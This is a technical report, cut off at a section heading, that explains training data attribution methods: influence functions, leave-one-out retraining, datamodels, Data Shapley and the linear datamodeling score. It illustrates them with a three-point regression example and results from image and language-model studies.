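# Attributing a model's predictions to training and reference examples: correlation and influence methods

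## The question, the terms and a small example

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. An image classifier, for instance, learns to label new photographs from ones that people have already labelled. Nobody writes its rules by hand, so explaining a particular answer can mean going back to the training data. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as measuring how much each "training entity" influences a model's behaviour. The entity is usually a single example, but it may be a word, a group of examples or a whole dataset. Engineers use the results to debug errors, find wrong labels, choose training data and trace where a language model picked up a fact.

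*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes a model that predicted whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days, using 127 features such as age and test results. The training data covered about 20,000 patients, but only 24 were children under ten, and three of those had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had. The model trained on this altered data made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test data.

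Koh and Liang looked for the training patients that led the model to misjudge one of those children. The model's weights did not help much, since 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then scored every training patient for influence on this one prediction. The four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient on the list. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the model towards its mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. The result is unusually clear because Koh and Liang had introduced the fault deliberately, and errors that arise naturally may not trace back to so few patients.

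### Terms and signs

A labelled example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is its label, the answer that the model should give. The model computes its output from x using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label, then converts the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how far the output is from y. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of y, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to one.

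Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training examples small. It uses the gradient, a vector that gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Many small steps in the direction opposite the gradient reduce the loss. Retraining means repeating this whole process on altered data.

The query is the input whose prediction needs explaining, together with a label. An attribution score is one number for one example and one query. Computing it requires choosing an output function, which is the quantity to measure for the query, such as its loss, a logit, or the margin of one label over the others. This choice can change how the examples rank. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed exactly how one extra training step on each image would affect a query in a small classifier of clothing images. Ranking the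 images by their effect on the query's logit gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on its loss.

In this report, a positive score means that the example lowers the query's loss, and a negative score means that the example raises it. Some papers use the opposite sign, and their results appear here with the sign reversed. Koh and Liang's basic formula gives the rate at which the query's loss rises as a training example gains weight, so helpful examples have negative scores. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) also treats the examples with the lowest scores as the most helpful. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), however, a positive score marks an example that pushes the prediction towards the correct label.

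An example is "helpful" if it supports the label attached to the query. That label may be the true answer or the model's own wrong answer, so helpful examples can be the ones that supported a mistake.

### Three points and a line

A model with one parameter is enough to illustrate most of the important ideas. Let the model be y = θx, a line through the origin with slope θ, and let the loss on a point be ½(y − θx)². The training points are A (1, 1), B (1, 3) and C (2, 4). The query Q is (1, 3), which has the same values as B but is not used in training.

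The slope with the smallest total loss is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is (1 + 3 + 8) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 2. The model therefore predicts 2 for Q, whose label is 3, so Q's loss is ½ × 1² = 0.5.

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the model's loss on the query after retraining without the example, minus its loss on the query when trained with it. With three points, each retraining takes one line of arithmetic.

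| Point removed | New θ | Q's loss | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 0.50 | |
| A (1, 1) | 2.2 | 0.32 | −0.18 |
| B (1, 3) | 1.8 | 0.72 | +0.22 |
| C (2, 4) | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

B helps because it agrees with Q, and A harms because it contradicts Q. Removing either point moves the slope by 0.2, but the two effects differ in size because the loss is squared: widening the gap between prediction and label raises the loss more than narrowing it by the same amount lowers it. If the output function were the prediction itself, A and B would have effects of equal size.

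Removing C doesn't change the model, even though C has the largest input of the three, because the line with slope 2 passes exactly through it. The gradient of a point's loss is −(y − θx)x, and at θ = 2 the gap y − θx is zero for C, so its gradient is zero. The gradients of A and B at θ = 2 are +1 and −1. These cancel without C, so retraining on A and B alone returns the same model.

C matters even though it ranks last under leave-one-out, where its score is zero because A and B alone would produce the same slope. If training starts from θ = 0, the initial gradients for A, B and C are −1, −3 and −8, so C accounts for two thirds of the first step towards the final slope. C also steadies the fit. Without C, removing A would move θ from 2 to 3 and cut Q's loss by 0.5 instead of 0.18. C ranks first when the intervention is a small change to a label. Raising C's label by 0.3 lowers Q's loss by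 about 0.095, while raising A's by the same amount lowers it by about 0.049.

Classifiers behave in much the same way, except that the influence is almost zero rather than exactly zero. Koh and Liang's influence formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, contains a factor that shrinks as the model gets more confident about the training example, so examples with a high loss have more influence. Deng and colleagues report that some researchers regard this as a defect because it ranks confidently predicted training examples as uninfluential. For C, though, exact retraining gives the same result as any approximation would, so the objection must be to the leave-one-out question itself.

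Unlike fitting the line, training a neural network twice on identical data can produce different parameters, so a single retraining mixes the effect of the missing example with random variation between runs. Li and colleagues therefore define influence as an average over that randomness.

### What would change, what moves together, what looks alike

Leave-one-out retraining measures what would change if an example were removed from the training set. This is easy to confuse with asking which examples' losses correlate with the query's, or which examples the model represents similarly to the query. Each question can be answered with a ranked list of examples, and the three lists can look equally plausible.

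To see which losses rise and fall together, take three slightly different models, with slopes 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. Q's losses under them are 0.72, 0.50 and 0.32, and B's are the same. A's losses are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.72, and C's are 0.08, 0 and 0.08.

Covariance summarises such a pair of lists by multiplying, for each model, the two losses' deviations from their own averages, and then averaging these products over the models. It is positive if the losses tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Its size depends on how much the losses vary. Dividing by both standard deviations removes that dependence and gives the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches −1 or 1 only when one loss is a straight-line function of the other. The Spearman rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both losses rank the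 models in the same order, even if the relation is curved. The linear datamodeling score, a standard test of whether an attribution method predicts the outputs of retrained models, uses the Spearman correlation.

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In practice the vectors may be gradients or the internal activations that a network computes for an input, which are called representations. The toy model has no internal activations, so its input x serves as the representation.

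The table applies each measure to the three training points and to one newcomer, R (3, 9), which the model never trained on.

| Example | Leave-one-out effect on Q | Covariance with Q's loss | Pearson | Spearman | Cosine of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | −0.18 | −0.027 | −0.99 | −1 | 1 |
| B (1, 3) | +0.22 | +0.027 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| C (2, 4) | 0 | +0.0004 | +0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| R (3, 9) | none to measure | +0.241 | +1 | +1 | 1 |

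For A, B and C, the covariances largely agree with the retraining results. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) supports this agreement with a result from statistical physics. Over a suitable distribution of models, the rate at which a query's expected loss changes as a training example gains weight equals minus the covariance of the two losses. A positive covariance therefore means that the example helps, because giving it slightly more weight lowers the query's expected loss.

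The link does not hold for R. Its loss is exactly nine times Q's at every slope, so the correlation is perfect and the covariance is the largest in the table. But R was not used to train the model, so there is nothing to remove. R is a reference example, which is an example used to explain or steer a prediction and need not have been in the training set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses such examples to check models for hidden faults. It assumes the checker has the model and a small set of trusted examples but no access to the training data. The paper therefore changes the question from "which training sample caused this behavior?" to "can any trusted sample ..." It usually scores the match by Pearson correlation, because anomalous inputs tend to have losses that vary widely and can dominate a raw covariance.

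The cosine column can't distinguish the training examples here, because with a single positive feature every input points the same way. A richer measure of the inputs would not fully solve this. A and B have opposite effects on Q, but both have the same x as Q, so no measure computed from x alone can separate them. Li and colleagues make this point more generally, noting that the usual similarity scores ignore the training example's label.

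Real images show the same gap. Koh and Liang trained a neural network's final layer to tell dogs from fish and looked for the training images that most helped it recognise one particular fish. Some were dogs that the network represented very differently from the fish. In their digit data, a handwritten 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7.

It is still fine to report similarity, as long as it is described as similarity. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a language model that retrieves the training text whose representations most resemble those of its output. They say that this does not measure training influence, which would require estimating the effect of retraining.

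For language models, "attribution" can also mean citation. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source contributive if it influenced the model to produce an output and corroborative if it supports the output as correct. A statute that was never in the training data can corroborate a clause in a generated contract, and a training document can have influenced that clause without containing anything relevant to it.

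### From regression to neural networks

Statisticians were judging data points by what happens without them before machine learning researchers took up the idea. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what he called "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", where an estimator is any rule that turns data into an estimate, such as taking the mean. He was concerned with robustness, or how far a small disturbance in the data can move the result. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed deleting one point, refitting the regression and measuring how far the estimates move. He showed that this can be calculated from the full fit, without running the extra regressions. His measure multiplies how badly the model fits the point by how much weight the point's position gives it in the fit. On the toy data,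 it is 0.24 for both A and B. It is 0 for C because the model fits C exactly, even though C's position gives it by far the most weight. In a set of yearly employment figures from 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the worst fit, but removing 1951 moved the estimates most. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

Cook's distance is never negative, so it does not distinguish A from B. It shows that the line moved, but not whether the move was good or bad for a given query. Koh and Liang measured the effect on the loss of a chosen test example, which can be positive or negative. They estimated that effect from a single trained model using influence functions, which calculate how the model's parameters would respond to a slight change in one training example's weight. They also made the calculation feasible at a new scale. Their digit classifier had 55,000 training images and 7,840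 parameters, while much of the earlier statistical work used very small datasets, in one case with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Deng and colleagues date the surge of newer attribution methods to Koh and Liang's paper.

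## Correlating an example's presence with the prediction across retrained models

Because a neural network varies from run to run, measuring leave-one-out effects takes many retrainings for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put the cost at millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 examples, and that buys a standard error of only about 0.1 on each example's effect on the probability of a correct answer. They made the problem manageable by leaving out many examples at once, at random:

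1. Draw a random subset of the training set, such as half of it.
2. Train a model from scratch on the subset and record its output for the query.
3. Repeat with a new subset, hundreds or thousands of times.
4. For each training example, compare the average output of the runs that contained it with the average output of the runs that did not.

If the output is a loss, the score is the average loss without the example minus the average with it, so that helpful examples score above zero. For an output that should be high, such as the probability of the correct label, the subtraction goes the other way. Every run contributes to the score of every training example, so the number of runs needed for a given precision no longer grows with the size of the training set. The same models can also be reused for any number of queries.

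This difference of means is a covariance in disguise. Let P be 1 in runs that contain the example and 0 in the others, and let L be the query's loss. Suppose a share p of the runs contain the example, with average loss m₁, while the rest have average loss m₀. The covariance is the mean of P × L minus the product of the two means:

Cov(P, L) = p·m₁ − p·(p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

The variance of P is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives m₁ − m₀, and the score is the negative of that difference. Correlation instead divides the covariance by the standard deviations of P and the loss. The loss has the same standard deviation for every training example, and P does too if every example appears in the same share of runs. In that case, ranking the examples by correlation gives the same order as ranking them by difference of means.

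### All the pairs from three points

The toy training set has three subsets of size two, which are the same subsets used in leave-one-out retraining. But each example's score now comes from comparing the one run without it with the two runs that contain it.

| Example | Q's mean loss with it | Q's loss without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| B (1, 3) | 0.41 | 0.72 | +0.31 |
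| C (2, 4) | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.02 |

Dividing the covariance of presence and loss by the variance of presence gives the same result. For A, this is 0.0644 / 0.2222 = 0.29.

C's score was exactly zero under leave-one-out, but it isn't here. No run contains all three points, so C is present only when A or B is missing. The runs with C have slopes of 1.8 and 2.2, and the run without it has a slope of 2.0. The average slope is the same with or without C, but the loss is squared, so it rises more at 1.8 than it falls at 2.2. If the output function were the prediction itself, C would still score zero. Fixing the subset size also forces the three scores to add up to zero, because including one example means leaving out another.

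### Why random drawing makes the correlation causal

A correlation between an example's presence and the model's output would prove little about the example's effect if the training subsets were simply the data that different teams had chosen. Suppose several teams each trained a language model on a different crawl of the web, and the models whose crawl included a certain encyclopedia article answered a query better. The article may have made no difference, since those crawls could also have contained more good text of other kinds, or their teams could have trained for longer.

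When subsets are drawn at random, whether an example is included does not depend on its content, on which other useful examples are available or on the random numbers that start the training run. Apart from the example itself, the runs with it and the runs without it differ only by chance, and these differences shrink as runs accumulate. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore treat the procedure as a randomized experiment, like a drug trial in which the treatment is training on the example.

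The result is an average causal effect, a single number that can combine opposite effects from different training sets. Adding C to a training set that contains only A cuts Q's loss from 2.00 to 0.72, but adding C to a set that contains only B raises Q's loss from 0 to 0.32. The result also averages over all the models that the training procedure might produce, so it can't explain a mistake that one particular model makes because of an unlucky start.

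Feldman and Zhang set out to estimate the average change from adding the example to a random set of m − 1 others. Estimating this exactly takes runs on subsets of m that contain the example and subsets of m − 1 that do not. They use size m for both, which halves the number of runs, arguing that one image more or less makes essentially no difference to the model. This is reasonable with tens of thousands of images but fails badly with three points, where the exact average for C is +0.48 (the mean of 1.28 and −0.32) and the shortcut gives −0.02. Strictly, the shortcut measures the effect of replacing a randomly chosen other example with this one.

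### Single images that decide a prediction

Feldman and Zhang applied the method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and to two collections of photographs, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, with each model trained on a random 70% of the images in its training set. The 70% share is a compromise, because larger subsets come closer to leave-one-out on the full data but leave fewer models trained without any given image.

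The output was whether the model classified the query correctly, so a score of 0.15 means that training on the image raised the probability of a correct answer by 15 percentage points. Feldman and Zhang wanted to test an explanation of why networks memorize odd-looking examples. According to this explanation, rare kinds of image make up a large part of real datasets, and a network can classify a rare test image correctly only by memorizing the one training image that resembles it. They measured memorization as an image's influence on itself, which is how much more often models classified the image correctly when they had trained on it.

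They then looked for same-class pairs of training and test images in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 35 pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those had only one such training image. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. In most of the pairs with weaker influence, the two images also looked very similar.

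A follow-up experiment supports these scores. Feldman and Zhang removed all the high-influence training images from CIFAR-100 and retrained the model 100 times. Accuracy on the test images paired with the removed ones fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Because they removed the images together, the experiment confirms their combined influence but doesn't check each pair. The pairs include only about 9% of the test images in CIFAR-100 and 3% in ImageNet. For the rest, no memorized training image of the same class reached the influence threshold.

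### Datamodels

Finding a few strong pairs is a narrower goal than predicting what a model would do after training on any given subset. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took on the wider one. A datamodel is a simple formula, fitted separately for each query, that takes a list of which training examples are present and returns a predicted output. Their version is linear:

predicted output = w₀ + w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

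Each P is 1 or 0 as before, and each weight w is the attribution score of one training example. Fitting minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty, known as the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits a query that depends on only a small part of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues used the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit as the output. This margin shows by how much each prediction was right or wrong, not only whether it was right.

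Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and 150,000 on random halves of a satellite image collection. To test the CIFAR-10 datamodels, they drew new subsets, trained 100 models on each and averaged the margins. The predicted margins and these averages had a Pearson correlation above 0.99. The researchers say they have very little justification for why a linear formula should work so well on networks that are far from linear.

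Without the penalty, datamodels fitted to all 300,000 models predicted new subsets worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty. Ilyas and colleagues also proved that, with half-size subsets and unlimited runs, unpenalized regression on right and wrong answers gives the same scores as the difference of means, up to a constant factor. Because the subsets are drawn at random, the examples' presences are almost uncorrelated, and fitting all the weights jointly has little correlation to correct for. Joint fitting helps when the number of runs is limited.

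Training images with large positive or negative weights tended to look like the query image. Those with positive weights tended to come from its class, and those with negative weights from other classes. When crowd workers compared CIFAR-10's test images with the training images that had the largest weights, a majority judged that about 10% of the test images showed the same scene as a training image.

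Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to find predictions that depend on few examples. For each of 300 test images, they looked for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make retrained models misclassify it. Removing roughly 200 training images, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. They retrained models without the chosen images and confirmed the errors in over 90% of the 300 cases. Mislabeling training images had a stronger effect than removing them, and 35 wrong labels could flip half of the predictions.

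These removals test the causal reading under new conditions. The CIFAR-10 datamodels were fitted using half-size subsets of the training set, but here they were used to predict the effect of removing a small, deliberately chosen group from the full set. Over groups of 10 to 1,280 images, predicted and actual effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. On the satellite images, with datamodels fitted using 75% subsets, the correlation was 0.94.

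### Duplicates, subset size and Data Shapley

Redundant examples can lower one another's scores. Suppose that models classify a query correctly exactly when their training subset contains at least one of k near-identical images, and that each image enters the subset independently with probability p. One copy makes a difference only when the other k − 1 are all absent, so its score is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

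| Copies | 10% subsets | 50% subsets | 70% subsets | Leave-one-out on the full set | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.1 |

The ten copies together decide the prediction in every row and column, but at 70% none of them would stand out from thousands of irrelevant images. Lin and colleagues found the same problem with a version of CIFAR-10 in which some training images were deliberately altered to teach the model a wrong label. Removing up to half of the training set at random had no effect on the model's confidence in that label, so each altered image had an effect close to zero on the full set. The effect appeared only in smaller subsets, somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data.

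Small subsets also have a drawback. Ilyas and colleagues contrast a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky with an unusual image that depends on two or three training examples. Large subsets always contain enough planes, so no single one gets much weight, while small subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, which lets the regression spread the credit over its members. For the unusual image, small subsets nearly always lack some of the few examples that matter, and the regression tends to spread their effect over many other missing examples. In some comparisons, datamodels from 10% subsets identified near-duplicates of the query that datamodels from 50% subsets missed, and in others the reverse happened.

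Data Shapley avoids choosing a single subset size by averaging over all sizes. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, adapted it from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. An example's value is the average change in performance from adding it to a random subset of a given size, averaged over all sizes with equal weight. An example that never changes performance gets zero, and two interchangeable examples get equal values. Values for separate test examples can be added, so the method works for one query or a whole test set. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by shuffling the training set, adding examples one at a time and retraining after each addition. They stop once performance is close to that of the full model, because later additions change little. Lin and colleagues showed that random subsets lead to the same quantity if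 the inclusion probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each run. The last column in the table of copies shows Data Shapley, which gives each of the k copies 1/k of the credit.

Covering every size includes very small training sets, which can dominate the result. This happens in the toy example if an untrained model has a slope of zero, and therefore a loss of 4.5 on Q.

| Example | Leave-one-out | Same-size pairs | Added to one other point | Data Shapley |
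|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | −0.18 | −0.29 | −0.36 | +0.65 |
| B (1, 3) | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.84 | +1.85 |
| C (2, 4) | 0 | −0.02 | +0.48 | +1.49 |

A contradicts Q, but its Shapley value is positive because a model trained on A alone predicts 1 for Q, while an untrained model predicts 0. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to 4, the full drop in Q's loss from 4.5 to 0.5. This property distinguishes equal weighting of the sizes. Lin and colleagues point out that other weightings treat examples just as consistently, but their scores do not add up to the total.

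All four columns are correct. Li and colleagues argue that influence has no definite value until someone specifies the output, the intervention and the training process, and subset size is part of the intervention. Someone deciding whether to delete one record needs a measure close to leave-one-out. Leave-one-out would be a poor guide for dividing a payment among people who supplied similar records, because it could give all of them nothing.

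### How many runs are enough

The error in a difference of means falls with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Feldman and Zhang proved a bound on the expected squared error, which for 70% subsets gives a typical error of at most about 0.035 with 4,000 runs and 0.05 with 2,000. The true errors are smaller, because the bound allows for queries whose outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An influence of 0.15 is much larger than these errors, but one of 0.01 could be noise.

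Noise is a bigger problem when searching for the largest scores. CIFAR-100 has 500 million possible pairs of training and test images, and noise will push some of them over the selection threshold. When Feldman and Zhang ran the selection twice, with 2,000 models each time, they got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list appeared in the other. Agreement dropped clearly at thresholds around 0.1, which is partly why they chose 0.15.

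Lin and colleagues control false discoveries by adding a dummy for each example to the regression. Each dummy is randomly marked present or absent but isn't used in training, so any weight it receives is noise. They use the dummies' weights to set the cut-off for flagging real examples. In one test they hid 50 altered images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 and trained about 12,500 models. On average, 97% of the images they flagged were altered, but they found only 54% of the altered images. The flagged examples are therefore fairly trustworthy, but an example's absence from the list is much weaker evidence that it had no effect.

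Training itself can cause most of the noise. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared the variance in outputs from retraining on the same subset with the variance from changing the subset. The first was 3.43 times the second for a small image network on CIFAR-10, but only 0.19 times for a language model that judged whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 times for one trained on Wikipedia text. If this ratio is λ, even a perfect prediction of the average output has a correlation of only 1/√(1 + λ) with the outputs of single runs, which is about 0.48 for CIFAR-10, 0.92 for the question task and 0.85 for the Wikipedia text.

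These ceilings help in interpreting the datamodels' correlation of 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues averaged 100 models per subset, which removes most of the training noise. They also pooled easy and hard test images, so a formula could score well partly by telling the easy ones from the hard ones. When they measured the Spearman correlation separately for each CIFAR-10 image and averaged the results, datamodels fitted to 100,000 models reached 0.32. The difference of means, using the same models and margins, reached 0.21. When the output was whether the answer was right or wrong, the difference of means reached only 0.05 with 100,000 models and 0.03 with 25,000. Feldman and Zhang's kind of estimate can therefore find the strongest influences on a query and still predict poorly how a model trained on a new subset will behave.

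Estimating datamodels by full retraining takes thousands or tens of thousands of models, according to Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) in *TRAK*, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this as their main drawback. Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" of sorts, accurate but often too computationally demanding to use. They turned the same idea into the linear datamodeling score, a test for methods that need less computation. Checking a set of scores with this test still requires retrained models, but fewer than estimating the scores does. Later work has tried to keep the random subsets while avoiding the retraining. *STRIDE* (2026) models the effect of each subset as a shift in the network's internal activations and uses those shifts to estimate scores for single examples.

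## Scoring an attribution method against retrained models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method's scores predict the behaviour of retrained models. Park and colleagues introduced it because they saw problems with other ways of judging a method. Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, exact leave-one-out effects and Shapley values require too much computation for large models, and success at a side task, such as finding wrong labels, depends heavily on the details of the task.

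For one query, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, usually half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the query, preferably as an average over several runs.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the recorded outputs.

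A method's overall LDS is its average LDS over many queries. Positive scores mark examples that lower the query's loss, so the output in step 2 should rise as the loss falls, as the negative loss does, for example.

The three-point example has three subsets of size two. One method scores each training point by multiplying its gradient at θ = 2 by Q's gradient, which is −1. The scores are −1 for A, +1 for B and 0 for C. Another method ignores the labels and multiplies the inputs instead, which gives 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

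| Subset | Q's loss | Sum of gradient scores | Sum of similarity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 0.32 | +1 | 3 |
| A, B | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.72 | −1 | 3 |

The gradient sums fall as the loss rises, so their rank correlation with the negative of the loss is 1. The similarity sums have a rank correlation of 0 because they are the same for the best and worst subsets, which differ only in whether they include B or A, two examples with the same input. Three subsets are far too few for a real test, since a method that ordered them at random would get a perfect score one time in six.

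The Data Shapley values for these points (+0.65, +1.85 and +1.49) also get a perfect LDS, even though A's value is positive and its leave-one-out effect is negative. When the subsets have the same size, adding the same number to every score shifts all the sums equally, so their ranks don't change. The LDS therefore tests how the scores compare with one another, and a method can do well with the wrong signs.

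Adding the scores also leaves out interactions between examples. If C helps Q alongside A but harms Q alongside B, a single score for C can't express both effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that different functions from subsets to outputs can share the same list of scores, in which case the LDS can't distinguish them.

### Seed noise and the ceiling it sets

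The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Averaging over R seeds per subset raises the best possible correlation from 1/√(1 + λ) to 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ is again the ratio of training noise to the variance between subsets. For the values of λ that Vary and colleagues measured, the ceilings are:

| Runs averaged per subset | CIFAR-10 images (λ = 3.43) | Question task (λ = 0.19) | Wikipedia text (λ = 0.39) |
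|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The formula is for Pearson correlation, but Spearman values are close to Pearson values in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.24 with one run per subset and 0.39 with five. For a given query, the noise shrinks every method's expected correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't favour one method over another. But it makes LDS values hard to compare between papers that averaged different numbers of runs.

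Averaging over repeated training runs takes a lot of compute. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) used 100 subsets for each task and between 10 and 100 runs per subset. That meant fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model, 1,000 times and training 10,000 small networks for each of two regression tasks. With a fixed amount of compute, more runs per subset also mean fewer subsets.

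To reduce the number of retrainings, Vary and colleagues train two models per subset, estimate the noise from how much the two disagree, and subtract its share from the variance of the outputs. With this correction, they reproduced the usual five-run LDS with between a fifth and half as many retrainings. They also corrected a smaller error. Spearman correlations computed from few subsets tend to be too close to zero, and averaging over more queries doesn't remove this bias. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it.

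The attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model the method started from. Averaging the scores over several models usually raises the LDS, so comparing one method that uses 50 models with another that uses one partly measures ensemble size.

Averaging over seeds also hides differences that can matter in practice. *f-INE* (2025) gives the example of two harmful data points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1%, but only one time in ten. Their average effects are equal, but the first is the better one to remove for someone who plans to retrain once, and the second is better for someone who will train many models and keep the best.

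### Subset size and the output function

With half-size subsets, the LDS tests how well a method predicts the effects of large changes to the training set. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) calls this kind of retraining "expected leave-some-out". A high score doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about deleting 1% of the data, and the LDS can fail to test whether a method finds redundant examples. A random half almost always contains at least one of ten near-identical images, so finding the group barely raises a method's score.

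For classifiers, Vary and colleagues, like many others, record the log-odds of the correct label, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the label's probability. With one run per subset, using the loss instead would not change the ranks, because both measures depend only on p. The choice matters when researchers average several runs, because one very bad prediction can dominate the average loss. Using only the label's logit can change the ranks even with one run, because the logit can rise while the probability falls.

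### Testing single removals

Leave-one-out correlation compares a method's scores directly with measured leave-one-out effects. In the three-point example, this is the same test as the LDS because every subset of two leaves out one point. With a large training set, noise makes the comparison much harder.

A rough calculation assumes that the effects of n examples add up. The variance of the output across random halves is then about n/4 times the variance of the single-example effects. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that factor is 12,500, while the noise between runs stays about the same. The noise ratio would therefore rise from 3.43 for random halves to roughly 43,000 for leave-one-out, and even a perfect method would have a correlation of only about 0.005 with single-run leave-one-out results.

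The test is more practical with a small dataset and tight control of the randomness. *LoRIF* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 1,024 text sequences and measured the effect of removing each of 50 sequences. It repeated this with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within each seed, the full model and the 50 reduced models had the same starting parameters and data order. Two gradient-based methods, LoGRA and LoRIF, reached average Spearman correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the effects averaged over seeds. Because the removed sequences were chosen at random, these figures describe accuracy on typical examples rather than the most influential ones.

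### Removing the top-ranked examples

Many users look only at the highest-scoring examples. A removal test deletes those examples, retrains the model and checks whether it does worse on the query. In the toy data, B has the highest gradient score, and removing it raises Q's loss from 0.50 to 0.72. C has the highest similarity score, but removing it doesn't change Q's loss.

In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images* (2023), Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes an average training run misclassify the query. A better method should find a smaller set. Their method ranked images from the query's class by visual similarity, using a network trained without labels. Removing at most 1,280 images chosen this way caused 55% of 100 CIFAR-10 test images to be misclassified, compared with 31% for datamodels fitted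 to 10,000 models and 28% for TRAK with 20 models. Datamodels fitted to 300,000 models did better than visual similarity.

Park and colleagues had found that similarity of representations did poorly on the LDS. The two results are compatible, partly because the similarity measures differed and partly because the tests measure different things. A method can pass a removal test by ranking enough of the helpful examples near the top, without identifying harmful examples or estimating the size of any effect. Considering only images of the query's class also supplies label information that similarity lacks. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) applies this restriction to all methods because some favour that class anyway.

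A second test is to remove the lowest-scoring examples, after which the retrained model should do better on the query. *LoRIF* ran both tests on 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, which rises as a language model assigns lower probability to a text. Removing the lowest-ranked 10% of blocks cut the queries' perplexity by 2.65, and removing the top 10% raised it by 7.87. Part of any such change comes from training for fewer steps on less data. Comparing two methods that remove the same number of examples avoids this problem.

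### A good LDS with the wrong top ten

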